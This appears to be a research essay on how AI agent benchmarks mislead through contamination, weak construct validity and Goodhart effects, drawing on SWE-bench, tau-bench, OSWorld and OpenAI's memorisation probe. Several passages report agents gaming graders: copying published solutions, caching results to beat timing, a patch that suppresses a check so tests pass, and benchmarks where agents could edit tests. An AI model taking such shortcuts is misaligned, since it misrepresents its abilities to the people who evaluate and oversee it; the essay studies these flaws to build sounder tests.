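# Contamination, construct validity and Goodhart effects in the evaluation of AI agents

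## From fixed questions to records of action: what changes in a test

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps. It can open files, run programs, search the web or book a ticket, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers and researchers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Companies use these scores to help decide whether to release a system. The European Union's AI Act also requires some providers of general-purpose models to run standardised evaluations, but El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act gives little guidance on what they should contain.

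Examination boards have long known that a score can mislead because pupils saw the questions in advance, because the exam tested a different ability from the one intended, or because a school drilled its pupils until a high mark indicated little beyond preparation for the exam. In the study of AI, these problems are called contamination, poor construct validity and Goodhart's law. Tests of agents have all three, including in forms that tests made of fixed questions never had.

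### One question, one repair

Until recently, the usual test item for a language model was a question with an answer key. MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions. The evaluator sends the model a question, the model picks a letter, and a program compares the letter with the key. Often the evaluator instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on, without having it write an answer. Either way, the evaluator decides beforehand every word the model will see.

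Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects. Users of these projects report faults as "issues", and programmers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. From about 90,000 pull requests, Jimenez and colleagues kept 2,294 that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model gets the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the project's code from before the fix (on average some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines). It has to return a patch, which is a set of edits; the developers' own patches touched 33 lines on average. *SWE-bench* has had many successors. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other programming languages, for faults in visual interfaces and for writing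 new features.

One of these tasks, sympy-22714, concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the library could not create the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation of expressions was switched off. It gave the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are real. The fault was in the check for imaginary coordinates. With evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number always returned a value that Python treats as true, so the check rejected every input.

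A language model only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot open SymPy's files by itself. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that offers it tools, turns its output into actions and keeps track of what has happened. In SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early scaffold designed for this kind of work, the model sees at most 100 lines of a file at a time. The scaffold discards edits that break the syntax and shortens all but the last five observations to one line each. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. The *environment* is whatever the agent can observe and change during the task, here the code, the command line and the installed programs. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task.

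*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run in three steps. The agent opens and reads the suspicious file, edits a faulty comparison, then runs the tests and reads their output. At each step the scaffold logs a thought, an action and an observation, and this ordered record is called the *trajectory*.

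The *grader* then turns the run into a score. Graders can be people, rules or another language model (an *LLM judge*), but for bug repair they are usually tests. The *SWE-bench* grader applies the patch to the old code and runs the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. The task counts as solved if the patch makes the failing tests pass and breaks no other tests in those files.

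An agent called CodeStory solved sympy-22714 by this standard. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares its patch with the developers' fix. The developers rewrote the check so that it explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is zero, while CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. That removes the user's error message, but it also lets SymPy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates. A test that tries to create such a point distinguishes the two patches, but the benchmark did not contain one.

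The scaffold strongly affects the result. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 *SWE-bench* tasks in several set-ups. It solved 2.67% when a search program picked the files and the model had to write the patch in one go, 11% when it could work step by step in a plain command line, and 18% inside SWE-agent. A score on such a test therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also points out.

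### The classical problems

When an exam paper leaks the evening before the exam, the marks mostly reflect who had a copy. Test designers call this item exposure, and *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) counts it among the risks that human testing has long had to manage. Language models learn from text collected from the web, where public test sets are also available, so a model's training data may have included both the questions and the answers, which is called *training contamination*. An accuracy score does not reveal it, because a remembered answer and a reasoned one earn the same mark.

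A *construct* is the ability or tendency that a test is meant to measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports treating the score as a measure of that construct, though psychologists disagree about what this requires. ROUGE, a traditional score for machine-written summaries, illustrates how a score can fail to measure the construct. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a summary that drops a "not" may score very well but have the facts backwards.

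ROUGE at least gives the same summary the same score every time. *Reliability*, the degree to which a score would recur if somebody repeated the measurement, is separate from validity, and static AI tests have trouble with both. El Filali and Bedar point out that details as small as the spacing of a prompt, or the marker that opens the text, can shift a model's score substantially even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

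Goodhart's law describes how a good measure can become a bad one. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), the British economist Charles Goodhart reviewed the UK's unhappy experience with a system of monetary control adopted in 1971. He remarked that a regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as worded in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). By then, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), monetary measures had broken down after central banks adopted them as targets.

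The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Later authors have distinguished several variants. In schools, the law appears as teaching to the test. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils have learned under normal teaching, but lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

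*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the pressure on AI benchmarks to selective reporting, tuning towards the raters' taste and training on data that includes the test items. It treats contamination as an extreme case of Goodhart's law. This view has some merit, but contamination also happens when nobody is trying to raise a score, such as when a crawler copies a public test into a training set unnoticed. The remedies differ as well, so it seems better to treat the two separately.

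### Scoring an answer and scoring a run

In a static test, the evaluator fixes a question, the model returns an answer $y$, and the score is a function $s(y)$, for instance 1 if $y$ matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The model cannot change the question, the key or $s$.

An agent's run has more moving parts. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The action may change the state of the environment from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$, and the next observation $o_{t+1}$ depends on both $a_t$ and $x_t$. After $T$ steps the run has produced a trajectory

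$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_T, a_T)$$

and a final state $x_T$. The grader computes a score from one or the other. Bug repair uses $s(x_T)$: do the tests pass on the code as the agent left it? A grader for a customer-service agent might use $s(\tau)$ to check that the agent verified the customer's identity before it paid out a refund. What the agent claims at the end is a poor substitute for either. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" when the thing to check is whether the database contains a reservation.

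Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, group everything that decides a score into an *evaluation protocol* with four parts, $\mathcal{P} = \{E, I, S, V\}$. $E$ is the environment. $I$ is the information flow, meaning what the agent can find out and when, such as whether it sees test results while it works or can access a later version of SymPy that already contains the fix. $S$ is the scoring function. $V$ is verification, meaning evidence that the agent earned its credit in a way that fits the claim people want to make. In the SymPy case, $S$ returned a pass, and the benchmark lacked the extra test that exposed the bad patch, which would have been part of $V$.

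By their criterion, a score supports a claim about an ability only if the protocol keeps that ability necessary for success. Fixed questions required little attention to $E$ and $I$ because there was nothing to explore. Benchmark designers then moved to simulators, sandboxes, full copies of software systems and live environments, and each gain in realism let the agent observe and change more.

### What the agent controls

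Since $o_{t+1}$ depends on $a_t$, the agent's actions affect what it reads next. An evaluator can check a fixed question for giveaways before giving it to any model, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent may find when it has thousands of files, a command line and perhaps the web. It may find the answer itself, in a published fix or a solution file that someone forgot to delete. This is a *run-time leak*. Shao and colleagues audited 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of science problems whose solutions appear in published papers. In 331 of them, they found that the score rested on a *shortcut*, a way to earn the score without the ability that the task should require. In most of these runs, the agent had found the source paper and copied the solution. Looking up a paper is ordinary scientific conduct, and it undermines the measurement here only because people read the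 score as a sign of independent derivation.

The agent also produces part of $x_T$, which the grader grades. Shao and colleagues constructed a probe in which a benchmark ran a program once to warm up, then timed it on the same inputs. The program stored its results during the warm-up, so the timed run only had to look them up. Storing results is a legitimate programming technique, and a reviewer who saw only the code might well have approved it. Raising a score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*. *SWE-bench* limits one form of it, because its grader applies the patch to the original code together with the developers' own tests.

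Many different trajectories earn the same score. The function $s$ gives a 1 to every run that ends in an acceptable state, whether the agent found the fault in SymPy or suppressed the check. Failed runs also differ. Ayyad and colleagues note that one agent gets stuck repeating a command and another never runs the tests, and both get a 0. Sometimes a 0 is wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy and worked out a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, but the run was scored as a failure.

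In return, the evaluator gets the trajectory, a log of which files the agent opened, what it searched for and what it did next. Answers alone would not show this. With the log, an auditor can tell an agent that opened a forbidden file but did not use it from one that copied the contents into its answer. However, a model that memorised the fix during training has no need to look anything up, so its actions may not reveal the memorisation. Shao and colleagues labelled a sample of 53 runs by hand and found three in which the agent had produced a memorised answer without using any tool. They classed these three as outside the scope of their audit.

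### What a score of 60% could mean

Suppose a team tests an agent on 200 bug-repair tasks, with one scaffold and one run per task, and 120 runs pass. The score is 60%. Later sections return to this example.

The team has observed only that this model, in this scaffold, left behind code that passed the tests in 120 of 200 runs. They would probably like to say that the agent can repair about 60% of the bugs that programmers run into. The 200 tasks are almost certainly not a random draw from all such bugs, and even if they were, chance alone would leave a 95% interval from about 53% to 67%.

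Some of the 120 patches may also be like CodeStory's. Wang and colleagues estimated that wrong patches had inflated the success rates of the three agents they studied by 6.2 percentage points. That figure may well not carry over to a different agent and different tasks, but if it did, about 12 of the 120 passes would be wrong patches. Others may repeat a fix that was in the model's training data or that it came across during the run. Some of the 80 failures may be sound repairs that the tests rejected.

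Because the team runs each task only once, it also cannot tell an agent that always repairs the same 120 of the 200 bugs from one that has a 60% chance of repairing each bug. Both score 60% on average. If the team ran every task again, the first agent would repair the same 120 bugs, while the second would repair only about 72 bugs both times. A programmer who has to decide which bugs to hand over would find the first agent much more useful. A team that only wants to know whether this month's agent beats last month's might not care about the difference.

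## Stating the claim and choosing tasks that test it

An evaluator has to decide which claim a score should support before choosing tasks. A programmer who wants to hand bugs to an agent and a team comparing this month's agent with last month's can both cite a score of 60%, but they use it to make different claims.

To support a claim that one model repairs bugs better than another, a team needs to test both in the same scaffold, so that the difference comes from the models. Preferably it uses several scaffolds, since one may suit one model better than the other. A claim about an agent is narrower. It says that a particular model, in a particular scaffold with a given set of tools and a given budget, repairs bugs of a certain kind, and the team can test that by running the product as it ships. A claim about usefulness at work is much broader, because usefulness also depends on which bugs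 turn up, how long a person needs to check each patch and how much harm a wrong patch does, and 200 test runs don't measure any of these.

The evaluator also has to choose whether to measure typical or best performance. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a large set of tasks is needed only to measure average performance. To find the best an agent can do, they prefer to study a few long, expensive runs, with a person available to help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

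### From the score to the claim

Psychologists have argued for 70 years about how to defend a claim based on a score. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, further studies find that the scores correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers (0.45), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit anxiety and make ambition unlikely.

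The psychologist Anne Anastasi thought that a test could be validated only against a specific outcome, and that any claim beyond it was "pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl replied that a pattern of correlations is evidence, and that people who use tests often have to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has a correlation yet. For agents, which position applies depends on the claim. A company that only cares about its own queue of bug reports can test an agent on a sample from the queue without using a construct, but a developer who advertises "software engineering ability" needs one.

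*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) gives a working method for applying this view. Kane complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave much less help with deciding which kind a particular case needs. In his method, the details of the interpretation determine the evidence required. The evaluator writes out every inference between the score and the claim, then checks whether each one holds.

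A later paper, Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, discusses four types of inference, which are easy to find in the bug-repair example:

- **Scoring:** a patch that passes the tests has repaired the bug.
- **Generalisation:** another 200 tasks of the same kind, or another run, would also give about 60%.
- **Extrapolation:** the agent would do about as well on the bugs in the team's own code.
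- **Decision:** handing bugs to an agent with this success rate saves the team work.

Good evidence for one of these does not support the others. A team could draw its tasks at random and still have a grader that accepts bad patches. Kane adds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones but also tend to be more useful.

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The current edition, from 2014, describes five kinds of validity evidence. The right-hand column below applies them to bug repair.

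| Evidence from | In a school test | In a test of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Experts judge whether the questions cover the curriculum | Programmers judge whether the tasks cover the bugs named in the claim |
| Response processes | Pupils explain their solutions, which shows whether they reasoned or applied a memorised routine | The trajectory shows how the agent arrived at its patch |
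| Internal structure | Results on questions about the same skill go together | Agents that repair one kind of bug well do so across all tasks of that kind |
| Relations to other variables | Scores agree with other reading tests, agree less with tests of logic, and predict later marks | Scores predict how many patches the maintainers of a project accept |
| Consequences | Teachers keep teaching the subjects that the test leaves out | Developers keep improving abilities that the benchmark leaves out |

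A claim needs evidence for every inference it relies on, but it doesn't need all five kinds. Under the *Standards*, a test's developer has to support the interpretation they propose, and anyone who uses the scores for something else has to supply the evidence for that use. For example, a company that picks a customer-service agent by its score on a programming benchmark would have to supply its own evidence.

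### What tasks leave out and what they add

Messick describes two ways a test can mismeasure its construct. In *construct under-representation*, the test omits important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the construct raises or lowers the scores. He warns that both occur in every assessment.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, as an example of a test that is too narrow to support some claims. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles large numbers. *SWE-bench* has a similar gap because it leaves out bugs that programmers fixed without writing a test. Much ordinary work starts with a vague request, but benchmarks in general, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, favour tasks that can be specified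 precisely and graded automatically.

Irrelevant variance can make a task too hard. An agent that could order the right product may fail because the shop shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. It may also reach a request limit, run out of time because a server is slow, or have a tool that cannot click a certain button. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer. Changes to websites since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, so the benchmark underestimated a leading open-source agent's performance on that section by 28 percentage points.

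Factors unrelated to the skill being tested can also make a task too easy. Messick's example is a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know well. The same problem arises for AI agents when a task has contaminated their training data, or when they can pass it without doing anything.

Whether an obstacle is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick notes that heavy reading demands distort a test of subject knowledge but belong in a test meant to predict success in a job that requires reading. Similarly, CAPTCHAs are noise if the claim is about a model's planning, and the evaluator should remove them or have a person solve them. But if the claim is that customers can let the agent shop unattended, a shop that blocks the agent is a real failure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that intervening by hand is impractical across hundreds of tasks. A large benchmark can at least record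 such failures separately, and Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation when an outside service goes down, so that an outage is not counted as a lack of ability.

### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how researchers define, build and analyse language-model benchmarks. From 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they selected the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark, which 29 experts then reviewed. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, though 47.8% of the definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from conveniently available data. To compare results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates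 or statistical tests.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search may also have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even so, 16% is low enough that only a very large error could bring the true figure to an acceptable level.

Bean and colleagues derived eight recommendations from the review: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, sample tasks representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. These apply to any language-model benchmark, whereas Zhu and colleagues wrote their Agentic Benchmark Checklist specifically for agents. The checklist is built around two conditions. *Task validity* means that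 an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent accomplished the task.

The checklist has ten items on task validity, including whether the environment still contains data from an earlier run, whether the agent can get at the answers and whether each task is solvable. Another 20 items concern outcome validity, and which of them apply depends on how the benchmark grades. The last 13 concern reporting.

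Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that large AI companies used or that had won awards, and assessed ten that had open code. They gave one point for each checklist item a benchmark satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm the flaws they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. Only MLE-bench reported any measure of statistical significance.

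The flaws behind these counts vary widely in severity. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, is one of the seven with flawed task validity only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, is included because the agent could access and change the tests, so it could have scored 100% without completing any of the jobs. The verdicts apply to the benchmarks as they were in early 2025, and several now have successors.

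### The airline agent that does nothing

One of the ten, τ-bench, has the agent act as a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop. The agent gets the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing its database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the correct final state, and for some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, check whether the ticket is refundable and decline if it isn't. In that case the database should end up unchanged, and the task doesn't require the agent's replies to include any particular text. An agent that stops immediately, without reading the rules or answering the customer, also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

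Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that printed the entire database did slightly better than the do-nothing agent, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because some tasks only checked whether a certain string appeared in the reply.

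Repeating the runs would not have exposed the problem. One measure of consistency, pass^k, is the chance that an agent passes a task in all $k$ attempts. For most agents it falls as $k$ grows, but the do-nothing agent scores 38% for every $k$ because its results never vary.

Zhu and colleagues classify the fault inconsistently. Their introduction calls it a failure of task validity, but in their detailed assessment τ-bench satisfies all ten task-validity items and loses its points under outcome validity. Either reading is possible. If the agent only has to leave the database alone, the grader is right and the task demands too little. If the agent also has to tell the customer why there will be no refund, the task is fine and the grader should not accept silence. The benchmark's builders have to decide which they meant before they can repair it.

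Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing distort its score. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, 19 of which can be passed this way, and an agent passes 23.

| Tasks | Agent | Do-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 that require no change | 8 (42%) | 19 (100%) |
| 31 that require action | 15 (48%) | 0 (0%) |
| All 50 | 23 (46%) | 19 (38%) |

The agent's total score is barely higher than that of an agent that does nothing, but the total obscures both a real ability and a failure that would matter to an airline. The agent passes 48% of the 31 tasks that require action, compared with 0% for doing nothing, although with so few tasks the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 65%. In 11 of the other 19 tasks, it changed the database when it should have left it alone, perhaps by refunding non-refundable tickets.

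Examiners sometimes correct multiple-choice marks for guessing by subtracting the chance score and rescaling the rest. Applying this correction with the do-nothing score gives (46 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about 13%. This greatly underestimates how well the agent carries out requests, because the formula subtracts all 19 free passes and the agent collected only eight. Reporting separate figures for the two groups of tasks is safer than any correction.

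### Checks to make before testing real agents

The easiest check is to write down the construct, including what it excludes. For the airline this might read: "The agent carries out requests that the rules allow, declines those they forbid and tells the customer why. Typing speed and knowledge of other airlines' rules do not count." Under this definition, an agent does not pass if it simply fails to respond to a forbidden request. Bean and colleagues suggest stating what a concept excludes when there is no consensus on its definition.

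The next step is a blueprint, a table of the kinds of task and how many of each the test should contain. For job tests, the *Standards* describe a process in which experts rate how important and how frequent the tasks are, and test developers draw a random or stratified sample from those with high ratings. A blueprint for the 50 airline tasks would have shown that 19 of them called for no change. If only one real request in ten called for no change, and the evaluator weighted the results accordingly, the do-nothing agent's score would drop from 38% to 10%, and the real agent's would rise from 46% to about 48%.

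The evaluator then runs agents that cannot have the ability. One does nothing, one acts at random, and one prints everything it can find. These runs take very little time, but of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, included a similar baseline, the results of a search engine. If a trivial agent scores well above zero, the evaluator can rewrite the tasks it passed. When the correct action is to refuse a refund, the evaluator can pair the task with a near-copy in which the ticket is refundable, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always pays out would then score zero.

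Every task also needs a reference solution, which the evaluator runs through the same environment and grader as the agents' work. If the reference solution fails, the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. *SWE-bench* uses the developers' fix as its reference solution. Four of the ten benchmarks had no automatic solver, including OSWorld, where rerunning one regularly would probably have caught the broken browser tasks. However, a reference solution only shows that good work can pass. τ-bench had one, and its grader still passed bad work.

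The last check is whether agents can pass the tasks in an easier way than intended. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. They found a shortcut this way in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. Agents succeeded suspiciously often at one type of attack, which was supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact that server themselves, and the grader counted this as a success too. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues blocked the direct connection. An evaluator can also remove something the task should require. If the airline agent scores just as well without the airline's rules, the tasks don't test whether it follows them.

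### When a language model plays the customer

Hiring people to talk to an agent for thousands of runs is expensive. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer instead, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The customer is therefore part of the environment, and any mistakes it makes affect the agent's score.

The simulated customer can make the task harder by mistake. It may give the wrong booking number, fail to make its assigned request or end the conversation early, and the agent then fails through no fault of its own. The simulated customer can also make the task too easy by stating its full request in the first message and accepting a refusal at once, whereas a real caller might leave out the date, change their mind halfway or argue. An agent that does well with cooperative customers has not shown that it can draw information out of a confused one, so the test under-represents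 the construct.

Suppose a reviewer reads the 16 failures among the 31 action tasks and finds that in three of them the customer gave false details. Removing those three tasks raises the agent's success rate from 48% to 54% (15 of 28). But the reviewer should read the 15 passes just as closely, because removing only the errors that hurt the agent would bias the result in its favour.

Evaluators can estimate the size of the problem by having a second model play the customer. If the ranking of the agents changes, part of the score depends on the simulator. An unchanged ranking does not rule out the problem, since both simulators may be unusually patient and articulate. For a claim about service to real customers, it would be better to have people play the customer in a sample of the tasks and compare the pass rates with those from the simulator.

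Some evaluators test agents in real settings instead of simulations. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had the model Claude manage a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. This avoided the risk that simulated customers would behave unlike people, but a single shop cannot provide a success rate or a fair comparison between two agents.

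## Checking whether the model learned the tasks in training

Even well-chosen tasks are much less useful if the model has trained on them. With a fixed question, the main worry is that the model remembers the answer. An agent takes many steps to complete a task, and memory can shorten any of them. In the SymPy task, a model that has trained on SymPy's code may know which file handles points and open it without searching. On a shopping site, it may know which menu leads to refunds. It may also have learned a sequence of commands that works on most bug-repair tasks, or patterns in how tasks are graded, such as that the tests often call a new function by the name the developers gave it.

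Some of this knowledge is ordinary expertise. A programmer who has worked on SymPy for years also knows where the code for points is. Such knowledge is part of the ability if the claim is that an agent can repair bugs in popular Python projects, but it inflates the score if the claim is about a company's private code, which the model has never seen. Remembering the fix itself undermines both claims.

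### Copies, practice and tuning

The simplest way for a model to learn the tasks is from text in its training data, which may contain the benchmark's own files, the original issue and its fix, or a later version of the project with the repaired code. A developer who removes every copy of the benchmark may still train on the current version of SymPy, which includes the fixes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) adds that synthetic training data can carry test material into a model less directly.

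In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in an environment, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, counted 39 representative models for issue resolution released between February 2025 and May 2026, and 24 of them used reinforcement learning. SWE-Gym, a collection of practice tasks, has 2,438 Python tasks with working environments and tests, according to *MemGym* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training in environments like *SWE-bench* teaches exploration and planning as well as writing code. These are real skills, but the model probably also learns quirks of the format, such as that the fix is usually small and in one file. A search for copied test items could miss this, because there may be none in the training data.

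Developers can also fit an agent to a test without training the model. They run it on the test tasks, read the failures, change a prompt or a tool and run it again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists prompt libraries and "repeated development cycles" among the places where public tasks end up. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its scaffold on the 200 bug-repair tasks, but the changes make no difference and every version has a 60% chance on each task. The scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of the 20 will average about 66%, so a team that publishes its best score gains about six points from luck. It can avoid this by tuning on one set of tasks and running the final version once on another.

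Test material sometimes goes straight into the scaffold. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, audited nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. In four of them, they confirmed that tasks, solutions or information about the tests had leaked into prompts, examples or the grader's inputs.

### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

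In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 *SWE-bench* tasks that software engineers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. It became a standard measure of programming agents. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because many tests rejected correct solutions and partly because of contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents the evidence.

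The first sign was that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django had added `edit_only` "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the parameter was in fact added in version 4.1.

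OpenAI then automated the questioning. For each task, GPT-5 questioned three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, its description, the developers' fix and the tests. Over 15 turns, it could change the instructions and the question, and supply the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the published examples.

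All three models reproduced fixes or details of the task descriptions. Given an ID and part of a sentence about Django's login code, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the condition that the fix adds. Given only an ID, Gemini produced details of the description, the corrected pattern for checking usernames, and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the four lines of code that the developers changed and the comment above them.

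The Astropy example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Opus quoted lines that the developers' fix deletes. Opus could have learned those lines from any older copy of Astropy, and an agent working on the task would see them anyway. The `edit_only` case is more worrying because the remembered detail is what the tests require.

The probe shows that each of the three models had trained on material from at least some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks showed strong contamination, and its questioner knew the answer and had 15 attempts to draw it out. An agent working on a task gets no such help and may never recall the fix. It may also recall something that the questioning missed, or recall the fix to a bug it could have repaired anyway. Measuring the inflation would require comparing the model's score with that of an identical model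 that had never trained on the tasks, which nobody has. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but this is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the inflation, because some of those passes may have been good guesses and memory may have helped with other tasks.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, counted the tasks that models appeared to recall. Human experts revealed each task description to a model piece by piece and checked whether its replies contained details they had not yet shown it. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks produced clear evidence of recall, and in more than 18% the model gave parts of the fix or the tests. The 65% figure uses a loose standard for recall, since it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function. A model that knows Django well could often work that out from half a description.

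A later score is also hard to explain without memory. By September 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*, so the agent failed only 15 tasks. But OpenAI's reviewers had found about 82 tasks with faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, so the agent must have passed at least about 67 of those. Memory seems at least as likely an explanation as the alternatives, which are that newer models have become very good at guessing what a project's developers would have done, or that the agent found some answers during the run.

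### Inferring memory from behaviour

Other researchers give models tasks that should be nearly impossible unless the models have memorized the answers. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, without any code, and asked them to name the faulty file. The best model was right on 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but no model got above 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. In a second experiment, they deleted the functions that the fix changes and asked models to rewrite them. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the developers' version. On mostly newer tasks from the same projects, 18.2% did. The second comparison is more convincing because both sets of tasks come from the same projects.

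The gap in naming files may have other causes. Some projects have a tidier layout, which makes the right file easier to guess, and OpenAI's engineers had selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions. To account for these differences, Yang, Qin and colleagues matched Verified tasks with other bug fixes from the same project, of similar age and size. They discarded 98 of their 199 pairs because at least one issue in the pair contained the name of the faulty file. In the 100 pairs they analysed, GPT-4.1 had the right file among its three guesses for 71% of the Verified tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23, so there may be no gap. However, the comparison tasks were also public before the model's training ended, so if GPT-4.1 had memorised some of those too, the gap understates the role of memory.

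The same ambiguity affects trajectories. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. It may have remembered where the fault was, but an error message often names the file, and a good programmer would go straight there too. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) treats writing the same solution in separate sessions as a sign of memorization, on the theory that real reasoning would produce some variety. That seems doubtful for small bugs, since many have one obvious fix that any competent programmer would write.

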